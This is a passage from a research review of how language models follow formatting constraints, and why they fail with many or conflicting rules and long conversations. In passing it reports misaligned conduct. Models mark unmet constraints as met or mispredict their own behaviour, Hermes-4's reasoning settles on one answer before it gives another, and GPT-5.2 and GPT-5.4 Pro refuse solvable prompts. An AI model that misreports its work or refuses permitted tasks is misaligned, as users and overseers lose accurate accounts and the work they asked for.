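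Another example from Hermes-4 is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The model wrote in its working text that the user wanted "USA", that the earlier "EU" answers were a mistake, and that the response should be "USA". It then answered "EU". The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but overall, reasoning raised Hermes-4's compliance on fixed outputs from 2% to 68%.

Camassa and Shiller also had the models predict their own behaviour. Just before the final question, the user described the instruction and the pattern and asked which one the model would follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted every time that it would follow the pattern. Reminding the model of the instruction was not enough to make it comply, but the question presented the two options neutrally, which may have made the pattern seem acceptable.

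Across all thirteen models, the predictions were right 83.5% of the time. Most of the correct predictions came from models that predicted failure and then failed. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases and followed it in 93%. The models in DriftBench had the opposite bias and marked nearly every constraint on their checklists as met. Neither kind of self-report reliably shows whether a model will comply.

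### Rules against trained conventions

Habits from training are harder to isolate than the effect of contrary examples, which are easy to add to a conversation. For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked for conventions in the example answers developers use to fine-tune models, then wrote requests that go against them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and a judge scores the answers. Two of its eight categories are about format. One asks for code without comments, and the other asks for things like ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks.

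| Model | Code without comments | Unusual text format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 82.9 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus (with reasoning) | 80.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (with reasoning) | 79.7 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-235B (without reasoning) | 85.4 | 21.7 |

In these English scores, Qwen3-235B without reasoning shows how uneven the problem is. It left out code comments as reliably as any model in the table, but failed most requests for an unusual text format. In the paper's comparison, it ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. Habits evidently differ in strength, and some may be easier to override because users often ask for the alternative. Users probably ask for code without comments more often than they ask for ten tips in one unbroken paragraph.

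Whether an output breaks a rule sometimes depends on how one reads the rule. When gpt-oss-120b was asked to describe 23 high-protein foods and "strictly avoid using bullet point format", it wrote a numbered list. The benchmark counts this as a violation, and most users would probably agree, but a numbered list contains no bullet points. Claude 4 Opus was asked to plan a trip without using a list or "segmented form". It avoided the list but divided the text into paragraphs. Both models replaced the most obvious version of their usual layout with the next most obvious one.

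The researchers also sampled up to 32 answers per question and kept the best. Four of the five models scored around 90 or more with 32 answers, so the models can usually produce a compliant answer. But any single answer may still be unlikely to comply. A model with only a 7% chance of complying on each attempt would succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 90% of the time.

The same conflict can affect the task itself as well as its layout. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave Qwen models familiar tasks, such as sentiment classification, with an instruction that contradicted the usual goal. Small models often did the usual task anyway. Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this failure, because a model that ignores the unusual instruction still gives the answer normally marked correct.

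### When a second task brings its own format

Habit can also affect an answer partway through. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added a second request to each of 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 types of constraint. The second request was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five school-level maths word problems from GSM8K. Verifiers checked the format of the whole response. Without the extra task, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B complied 86–89% of the time. With it, compliance fell by an average of 6.3, 10.8 and 3.2 points respectively, and by 20.7 points in the worst case.

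The losses depended heavily on the type of rule. The table shows the change in percentage points after the addition of one maths problem.

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Use JSON for the whole response | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write only in capitals | −17 | −17 | −22 |
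| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

With six prompts per rule, the figure for any one rule is unreliable, but the contrast between the top and bottom of the table is fairly clear. Mittal compares this pattern to human prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. On this view, a ban stays active at every token, while a required ending comes so late that the instruction no longer affects the output.

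The examples suggest a simpler reason. In one prompt, the response had to end with "Peace!", with nothing after it. o4-mini wrote a rap that ended with "Peace!" and then added the news summary that the second request had asked for. In another, o4-mini listed three dog names as three bullet points, as required, but then used another list to solve the maths problem, so the verifier counted seven items. In both cases, the model remembered the rule and applied it to the first task, but used its normal format for the second.

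Such cases are typical. Mittal examined 187 responses in which the model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. Of these, 169 fall into groups that Mittal mostly describes as following the rule in one part of the response but not in the rest. Many could be disagreements about scope. For example, if a user asks for a rap ending in "Peace!" and "additionally" for a summary, it isn't obvious that the summary must come first. Other failures are harder to excuse, such as when DeepSeek avoided commas while rewriting a sentence but then used two in the arithmetic, although the rule covered the whole response.

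The amount of extra work also doesn't predict how much compliance drops. When the number of maths problems rose from three to five, o4-mini's compliance rose from 71.1% to 82.4%, while DeepSeek's fell from 84.4% to 68.5%. If models broke the rule simply because they had more work to do, compliance should fall steadily as problems are added.

### What made compliance recover

Mittal then made the rule more prominent. The new prompt put it at the top under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", gave the added task, and closed with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions. Compliance was between 90% and 100% for all three models and all six kinds of added task, often higher than with the original prompts alone.

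The new prompt also left out the original writing task, which may explain as much of this large recovery as the emphasis does. Without a rap to finish or a list of dog names, the model had one task and one rule that plainly applied to it. Responses with one maths problem were also about half as long. In a separate experiment that varied only the closing reminder, mostly with several rules at once, the reminder raised compliance by just 2 to 6 points on average.

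The rules also seemed to make the models worse at the tasks themselves. The largest reported drop, in o4-mini's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%, compares results from different tests. The 93% is an average over single trivia, multiple-choice and maths questions without a format rule, while the 27% is for three maths problems in a row with a rule. Mittal attributes the drop to the model spending its reasoning on the format instead of the maths. With a rule, o4-mini got 86% right on single maths problems and 54% on sets of five.

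Nobody can tell how much of the 66-point fall is due to the format rule, because there is no score for three problems without the rule. The scoring may also contribute to the fall. For maths, the program takes the last number in the response as the answer, so a correct solution can fail if the required format puts another number after it. A format rule may well distract a model from its task, but 66 points is not a reliable estimate of that effect.

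### Compliance at the expense of the answer

A model can also follow a rule and give a much worse answer because of it. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. The researchers asked 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without simple bans on commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or words like "however". A judge then compared the two answers side by side and scored how comprehensive each was.

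| Model family | Change in score, base model | Change in score, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |

Non-compliance does not explain most of this loss. The tuned Llama and Qwen models followed the bans 94% and 96% of the time on average. The clearest exception was the ban on colons, which Llama followed only 66% of the time because it often wrote headings such as "Step 1:" out of habit. When Llama had to avoid commas, it complied 99% of the time, but its answers shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

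Some loss is expected from a ban on commas, since a detailed explanation is hard to write without them. But a ban on semicolons also lowered Llama's score by about a quarter, even though almost any explanation can do without them. The researchers argue that tuning ties detailed answers to a familiar layout with headings and lists, and that a ban makes the model drop that layout and give a short, plain answer.

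A second experiment supports this. The models first answered freely, then rewrote their answers to fit the ban. Llama's rewrites kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it followed the ban from the start. For Qwen, the figures were 59% and 13%. The models could therefore write long answers under a ban more often than they did. However, the experiment didn't measure whether the rewrites followed the ban, and a rewrite that ignored it would also have stayed long.

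The comparison with base models is not conclusive, and instruction tuning may have made the models more fragile, more obedient, or both. The paper gives compliance rates only for tuned models, and there is no reason to expect a shorter answer from a base model that ignores a ban on commas. The base models' answers also scored lower to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. For Mistral, the difference between the base and tuned models was small.

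The drop in quality is easy to miss. When the judge compared Llama's answers side by side, the bans lowered the score by 23%. When the same judge scored each answer separately, the drop was only 3.5%, because a short answer can look good without a longer one beside it. A verifier would detect even less of the drop, since it would pass almost every comma-free answer, however much the model had left out.

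## Several constraints at once

Users often set several constraints in one request, such as a table, a word limit and a list of terms to avoid. Repeating them all is hardly more difficult than repeating one, as the DriftBench results showed. Writing a text that satisfies them all is much harder, because the text fails if it breaks any one of them.

### How small failure rates compound

Suppose a model satisfies *k* constraints with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and failing one doesn't change its chance of failing another. The probability that they all hold is the product:

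p(all) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

If a model satisfies each of eight constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies all eight in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of outputs. The average output still satisfies 7.2 of the eight, so the per-constraint pass rate is high even though more than half of the outputs break at least one constraint. To satisfy all eight 90% of the time, the model would need to satisfy each one 98.7% of the time.

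When a request combines several constraints, the one the model follows least reliably lowers the overall success rate most. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time, avoided forbidden ones 95%, followed rules about bullet points 88%, and met a required sentence count 73%. If these failures are independent, the model would follow all four rules 60% of the time. Always meeting the sentence count would raise that to 82%, whereas always following the other three rules would raise it only to 73%.

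Multiplying the success rates for each constraint to estimate how often all of them hold assumes that failures are independent. Eight constraints that each hold in 90% of outputs would all hold in 90% of outputs if the failures always occurred together, but in only 20% if no output broke more than one constraint.

### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva's benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, tests how models handle a growing list of constraints. A program drew 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types, rejected combinations that could not all be satisfied, shuffled the rest and attached them to a topic. One example in the paper requires an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered about 4,500 prompts, and verifiers scored every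 constraint.

Vasileva found that the per-constraint pass rate, averaged over the models, closely follows

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each extra constraint multiplies the rate by 0.922. Vasileva fitted this curve to lists of one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. At eight constraints, the per-constraint pass rate is about 41%, but the all-constraints pass rate is 5.7%, falling to 1.4% at twelve.

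The table shows per-constraint pass rates for five of the models, and the smallest number of constraints at which each model satisfied all of them at once less than half the time.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | All-constraints rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
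| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

Vasileva concludes that models stop being reliable beyond five or six constraints, but this is true of only the best two of the fifteen models. Twelve fell below half at three constraints or fewer. The rules are also stranger than most users' own. One requires an exact number of characters, and another requires sentences whose word counts form a palindrome.

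Adding other rules reduced compliance most for rules about the whole text. Models produced an exact number of sentences or paragraphs 100% of the time when that was the only rule, but averaged over all list lengths, the rate was 54% for sentences and 40% for paragraphs. The success rate for avoiding a forbidden word fell only from 98% to 90%.

Part of the decline comes from the test's output limit, which was 4,096 tokens for most models. Some used many of those tokens on working text. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with that limit and second with 16,384 tokens. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five constraints instead of three. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed. A model that runs out of space or refuses fails the test without writing a text that breaks a rule.

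### Why 41% to the eighth power is the wrong prediction

If each constraint holds 41% of the time, the product formula gives 0.41⁸, or 0.08%. The observed 5.7% is about seventy times higher. The main mistake is raising an average to a power. If one model satisfies 80% of constraints and another satisfies 2%, they average 41%. But by the same formula, the better model satisfies all eight 17% of the time, so the average for the pair is more than 8%.

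Raising each of the fifteen models' success rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, and three quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5. Prompts also vary in difficulty. Models are far more likely to meet all eight constraints when the constraints are easy, and the easy lists account for most of the complete successes.

Failures also cluster within responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its final answer between the required tags only 47% of the time. In the other responses, the verifiers scored its working as well as its answer, and many constraints failed together. When Gemini used the tags, it tended to satisfy the whole list. Across the benchmark, it satisfied 42.1% of constraints and met every constraint in 39.4% of prompts, although the second figure gives more weight to short lists.

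### What near-independent failures establish

To test whether particular constraints interfere with each other, Vasileva calculated a correlation for each of 601 pairs. A value of 0 means that failing one constraint makes failing the other no more or less likely, and 1 means that they always fail together. The average was 0.067. The correlation was highest for pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a sentence count and an acrostic spelled by the first letters of the sentences had a correlation of 0.50, since a missing sentence breaks both.

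Vasileva concludes that constraints don't interfere with each other and that each one just adds another chance to fail. If so, choosing more compatible constraints won't help, and the only real remedy is to make models more reliable on each constraint. The correlations make it unlikely that a few bad pairs cause the collapse. But because they were calculated within lists of the same length, they can't show whether each added constraint makes all the others harder to follow.

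When GPT-5.5, the strongest model, has to satisfy eight constraints at once, most of the drop in its success rate comes from each constraint becoming harder to satisfy, and much less from having more chances to fail. It satisfied a lone constraint 98.4% of the time, but its rate per constraint fell to 80.2% when there were eight. If failures were independent, it would satisfy all eight 88% of the time at the first rate and 17% at the second.

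Weak correlations can also add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. In a simple statistical model (the beta-binomial) with a pass rate of 41% and a correlation of 0.067 between every pair, all eight hold about 0.5% of the time, six times as often as under independence. Vasileva's program had also removed the worst clashes by rejecting about 98% of random combinations of twelve constraints, whereas nobody screens a user's list this way.

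One of the paper's results on independence is an artefact. Models reportedly beat the independence prediction by 26 points when the prompt contained one constraint, but independence is only meaningful with two or more constraints. The prediction apparently uses pass rates averaged over all list lengths, which are too low for short lists.

### Does a near miss show understanding?

Vasileva also tries to separate understanding a constraint from keeping to it. Verifiers gave partial credit, so a 48-word text scored about 0.96 when the rule required 50 words, even though it failed the strict check. The "comprehension-maintenance gap" is the average partial score minus the strict pass rate. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average score was 78.6% and the pass rate 28.4%, a gap of 50 points. As the lists of constraints grew, compliance tended to decline faster for constraints with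 larger gaps (the rank correlation between gap and slope was −0.58). Vasileva interprets this as evidence that models understand these constraints but can't sustain compliance through the whole response.

The study did not test whether models could restate the constraints, so it is not direct evidence that models know rules and break them. Its evidence of comprehension is near misses, which can happen by accident. If a letter makes up 4% of English text, a writer unaware of the ban will still get 96% of the letters right. In a separate set of prompts with impossible combinations of constraints, responses averaged 98.4% partial credit for avoiding a letter, though only 32.9% avoided it completely. The gap between partial credit and full compliance therefore depends heavily on how each verifier awards credit.

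One of Vasileva's examples shows that partial credit can be a poor measure of understanding. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus worked out the pattern, drafted sentences, counted words and made corrections, but two of its three sentence pairs were still off by one word, so it scored 0.33. Llama 3.1 405B repeated its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which met the rule, and scored 1.

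The paper also contradicts itself about the banned letter. One passage lists it among the constraints that decline fastest, as an example of a rule that needs constant tracking, while another says added constraints don't affect it. The second claim is closer to the pass rates, which are 47% when the rule appears alone and about 45% in lists of eight or more. Models often break this rule even when it is the only one, and adding others makes little difference. That fits poorly with the theory that longer lists mainly hurt the rules a model has to track throughout.

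### Constraints spread over a conversation

Vasileva's prompts give all the constraints at once. ComplexIF spreads them over a conversation, which makes it possible to compare the effect of more constraints with the effect of more messages. The half checked by programs has 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user messages and one to three constraints drawn from IFBench. The opening message states one constraint, and later messages add any others. The model writes only the final response, which must satisfy every constraint. Xu and colleagues kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts.

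The table shows all-constraints pass rates by the number of constraints. Qwen3.6 27B answered with its reasoning switched off.

| Model | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% |
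| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% |

The length of the conversation had no detectable effect on the pass rate. Each extra message changed it by about half a point, upwards if anything, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as recent ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can keep track of the constraints but struggle to satisfy several at once. But the number of constraints is only part of the difficulty, since the average model failed two times out of three even with one constraint.

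A model can miss a constraint by very little. In one conversation, the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence of its poem with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the verifier failed the poem.

In ComplexIF, the per-constraint pass rate stayed between 33% and 40% as constraints were added, whereas it fell in Vasileva's study. The selection of conversations may explain this. A conversation with three constraints was kept only if a strong model could satisfy all three together, which removed many of the hardest combinations. ComplexIF is therefore weak evidence that constraints don't make one another harder to satisfy.

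Failures also tended to occur together in three-constraint conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 60.5% of the individual constraints in these conversations. If its failures were independent, it would have satisfied all three constraints in 22% of conversations, but it did so in 31.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to some conversations being hard in every respect.

The other half of ComplexIF, in which judges check requirements such as tone and audience, shows compounding more clearly. Models satisfied 90.6% of these requirements, but conversations averaged 6.8 of them. The share of conversations in which a model met every requirement fell from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with fifteen or more, while the share of individual requirements met stayed between 84% and 93%.

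### Does the order or the combination matter?

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a constraint's place in a list affected how often models followed it. They used MOSAIC, a set of 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, each with up to twenty constraints. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models more often followed constraints near the top of the list. Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with those near the end.

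Models may only appear to favor early constraints. Only lists of at least fifteen constraints have a fifteenth position, and models do worse on very long lists, so late constraints would look harder even if position had no effect. This can't explain a preference for late constraints, but other studies have found little effect of position. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and whether models follow it in lists of up to ten instructions. In Vasileva's shuffled lists, position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in pass rates. Moving a neglected rule up or down the list is therefore unlikely to help much.

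MOSAIC gives somewhat better evidence that certain constraints compete. When prompts asked for both easy reading and particular keywords, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral were more likely to miss one requirement when they met the other (correlations of −0.28 and −0.32, respectively). This is plausible because long product terms make a text harder to read.

Some of the other correlations are much less reliable. Purpura and colleagues report one of 0.87 between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language in DeepSeek-R1 8B. But the model passed each of these rules in more than 99.8% of about 2,000 responses, so the correlation depends on a handful of failures. The scoring is also lenient, because a constraint counts as followed if the response earns at least half the available credit.

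### Dozens or hundreds of rules

Developers sometimes give a model far longer lists of constraints in its standing instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested 10 to 160 rules at once on five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rules covered required and forbidden words, word counts, paragraph counts, and exact openings and endings. By 80 rules, no model produced a perfect response, whether the rules came as bullets, plain text, prose or a table. If a model followed each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 45% of its responses would be perfect, so the models must have fallen well short of 99% on at least some rules.

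Models do better with long lists that repeat one simple rule. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) had twenty models write a business report that included up to 500 given keywords. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed the outputs and estimated that compliance at 500 keywords ranged from 6.7% to 68.9%, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4 reached 44.6%, and 52.1% with more reasoning.

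These are per-constraint rates, so even the best reports left out about 150 keywords. The results are also out of date, since Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported roughly a tenfold improvement in 2026 on an updated version of the test. Keywords are easy to combine, however, because a model can put each one anywhere in the report, and including one seldom prevents it from including another. Eliav's rules also limit the whole text, which leaves the model less freedom as the list grows.

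### Constraints that cannot all hold

If a request asks for exactly five sentences and also for at least ten, a model can restate both rules correctly but must still break one. The useful response is to tell the user that the rules conflict. *ConInstruct*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, tested whether models do this. The researchers wrote 100 requests with six types of constraint each, then had GPT-4o generate extra constraints that contradict the originals. Human annotators checked and corrected the results.

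In one test, the researchers simply asked whether a request contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall *R* (the share of real conflicts that the model reports):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 87.3%. Scores in the sixties mean little, because about half of the requests contained a conflict and answering "yes" every time would score about 67%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9%.

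Models rarely mentioned a conflict when given only the request. With one or two conflicts, DeepSeek-R1 answered without comment 96% of the time and GPT-4o 97.5%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, pointing out the conflict in 45% of cases. With five or six conflicts, it responded with a request for clarification 83% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 still almost never mentioned them.

DeepSeek-R1 could therefore identify a conflict when asked but didn't mention it when writing, much as other models repeat a rule and then break it. The test can't show whether the model missed the conflict while writing or noticed it and carried on.

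When explicitly instructed to look for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests with a single conflict, up from 1%, but it also did so on about 40% of requests with no conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7% to 82% on requests with a single conflict, and asked about 28% of those with none.

When models respond to conflicting constraints without asking which to follow, the type of constraint influences which one they break. Some of Vasileva's impossible prompts banned a letter and required a word containing it, such as "telephone" with no "e". Models included the required words 73–100% of the time and avoided the banned letter at most 7% of the time.

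Order matters more when constraints contradict each other than when they are compatible. He et al. placed a contradictory constraint either before or after the original request and scored seven models. When the new constraint came first, the models satisfied it 26% of the time on average and the original one 62%. When it came last, they satisfied it 41% of the time and the original one 45%. A user who puts a correction at the end of a long prompt makes it more likely to be followed, but can't count on it to replace the old rule.

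## Long prompts, long conversations and fading attention

A user who sets a word limit at the start of a long conversation usually wants it to apply to every answer, but models often stop following it. One common explanation is that the model attends less to the constraint as other text accumulates. This would explain why a model can still find the constraint in its context and restate it when asked, yet break it in ordinary answers. There is good evidence that attention fades, but much weaker evidence that fading causes most violations.

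### How a constraint's share of attention shrinks

An attention head's weight on token *j* depends on a score, *s*ⱼ = *q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*, for how well the token's key matches the current query:

αⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)

The constraint's share of attention, π, is the sum of αⱼ over its tokens. If the scores stay the same, each new token makes the denominator larger and π smaller.

Suppose a constraint takes up 20 tokens and every other token has an attention score of 0 (the numbers are invented). The table shows the constraint's share of attention when each of its tokens has a score of 2 or 8.

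| Tokens in the context | Share with a score of 2 | Share with a score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 97% |
| 20,000 | 0.7% | 75% |

The middle column represents ordinary writing, in which the constraint is only somewhat relevant to the next word. The last column represents a direct question such as "What were my rules?", which produces a query vector that matches the constraint's tokens much better. The constraint can therefore receive almost no attention weight while the model writes an essay, yet receive most of the weight when the user asks about it.

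Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proves that dilution always wins in the end. If scores always lie between −*B* and *B*, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *i* others gets a share of at most

*P* × e^(2*B*) / (*P* + *i*)

This goes to zero as *i* grows, but the bound has little bearing on real conversations. In some layers of Pythia-160m, a small trained model, the highest and lowest scores for a single query typically differed by 17 or 18, which makes one token's weight more than ten million times another's. A model that scores a short constraint highly enough can keep attending to it through a very long conversation. The constraint's score has to rise by only about 2.3 each time the text becomes ten times longer to keep its share of attention the same.

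Xiang also measured how quickly a prompt's effect fades in small models in practice. Each model read the same human-written text after two different prompts, and Xiang compared the model's internal states between the two runs. After *t* tokens of the text, the difference was roughly proportional to *t*^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. At that rate, when the text becomes ten times as long, the difference falls to about 20–28% of its earlier value.

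The prompts in this experiment were ordinary sentences rather than constraints, and the text after them didn't depend on either prompt. In a real conversation, the model's own answers can carry a constraint forward. For example, if a user asks for French, the first French answer makes a second more likely, even if the model hardly attends to the original request. Xiang found that the language of a prompt could still be identified from text that a model had written freely after it.

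### Instruction drift between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed fading attention as an explanation for why chatbots stop following their instructions. They gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts, such as one to reply in French and one to be joyful, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. They then went back to each round, replaced the message to one chatbot with a test question, and had a program score how well the new answer followed that chatbot's system prompt.

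In 200 conversations with another chatbot, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from how that chatbot wrote. Li and colleagues then removed the other chatbot's instruction and concluded that it had not caused the drift.

To find out why, they tracked one attention head in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote an answer, but dropped sharply between answers. Simple dilution should instead lower the share slightly with every new token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

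Li and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. In the model's internal representation, its own text stays close to the text it has already processed, while a user's messages introduce something new. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer without feed-forward layers. They acknowledge that they have shown only that drift and falling attention occur together, and even that evidence comes from two different models.

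Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to match. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. Because a strong boost makes the model worse at other things, they compared methods at equal drops in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

In LLaMA2-chat-70B, split-softmax kept the chatbot to its instruction at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages or using classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the system prompt. However, split-softmax was better than repetition mainly in early rounds, and repetition was better in later ones. This somewhat weakens the case for split-softmax, because it is meant to counter fading, which should matter most late in a conversation. The comparison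 also used only five system prompts.

Later work has found similar drift in other models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance fell as conversations got longer, across several model architectures. The 2026 paper still describes fading attention as a hypothesis.

### Do failed answers attend less to the constraint, or more?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared answers that models wrote directly with answers they wrote after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers measured the average attention per token that each constraint in the prompt received while the model wrote its final answer. Reasoning usually lowered this average. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had hurt compliance than on prompts where it had helped.

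Part of the drop occurs because the reasoning adds text between the prompt and the answer, so attention is spread over more text. But this dilution can't easily explain which answers failed. If it did, longer reasoning should have done more harm, and the researchers found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and compliance.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, seem to find the opposite. They took problems that a model had solved and added constraints that its correct solution already satisfied, such as its length or certain keywords. The models then failed some of these problems. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91% of them again on average. On maths problems, seven models attended more to the constraints while writing failed answers than successful ones, especially towards the end.

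The two results are compatible because they concern different failures. Qi and colleagues counted an answer as failed when it did not solve the problem, even if it followed the constraints. In another of their tests, which added up to 16 required keywords, models satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Too little attention to a constraint might lead a model to break it, while too much might distract the model from the task. Alternatively, a model may attend more to the constraints because its solution is already going wrong.

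The studies also measured attention differently. *When Thinking Fails* averages the attention each constraint token receives over all layers. Qi and colleagues look only at the last four layers and adjust for how much of the context the constraint takes up. A simplified example (with invented numbers) shows how much this matters:

| | Early in the answer | Late in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the context | 200 | 2,000 |
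| Tokens in the constraint | 20 | 20 |
| Constraint's share of attention | 20% | 4% |
| Average attention per constraint token | 1% | 0.2% |
| Share of attention divided by share of context | 2 | 4 |

Attention to the constraint has fallen by four fifths by one measure and doubled by the other. In Qi and colleagues' data, the adjusted score rose during both successful and failed answers. The adjustment alone could produce that rise, but it can't so easily explain why the score rose faster in the failed answers.

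### Attention weight is not influence

Attention weights, even if measured perfectly, would not show how much a constraint affects the output. An attention head computes Σⱼ αⱼ*v*ⱼ, where αⱼ is the weight on token *j* and *v*ⱼ is a "value" vector containing the information the head takes from that token. A weight of 0.3 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.03, which is smaller than the 0.1 contributed by a weight of 0.02 on a value vector of length 5. Trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token in the context, although it carries little information. For this reason, Xiang calls attention weights a misleading proxy.

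A later token can also pick up a constraint indirectly, from an earlier token whose representation may already include it, without attending to the original words. And even when a head does attend to a constraint, the model may still violate it. Rana found that Qwen attended more to a forbidden word than to "Do not" about as often when it avoided the word as when it used it.

Experiments that change attention are more informative. Researchers can block all attention from the answer to the constraint and see whether compliance falls. If it doesn't, either the constraint reaches the answer indirectly or the model would have complied anyway. Researchers can also increase attention to the constraint and see whether compliance improves.

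### What happens when researchers increase attention

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, present a method called SpotLight that steps in only when the instructions receive less than a target share of attention, usually 10%. It then adds

log(target share / current share)

to the score of every instruction token. If the instructions have a 2% share, this multiplies their weights by five before the head rescales all weights to add up to one, which gives the instructions about 9.3%. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with an older method, PASTA, which weakens attention to everything else in a selected set of heads. SpotLight changes every head.

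Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on conversations with five turns and five instructions. Accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. For Granite 3.1 8B, an IBM model, SpotLight reduced the drop from 22.1% to 6.3%. This is fairly strong evidence that more attention to the instructions helps a model keep following them.

SpotLight's result is weaker evidence that a loss of attention caused the original decline. SpotLight also raised the all-constraints pass rate on ordinary IFEval prompts by 5 to 11 points, and those prompts have no earlier conversation in which attention could fade, so extra emphasis seems to help these models in general.

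The IFEval scores without SpotLight were also oddly low. Llama 3.1 70B satisfied only 57% of the constraints, compared with 90.7% in Qi and colleagues' tests and 85.6% in *When Thinking Fails*. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the task from the constraints, which may have made the constraints harder to follow. If so, SpotLight may partly be fixing a problem that the rewriting created.

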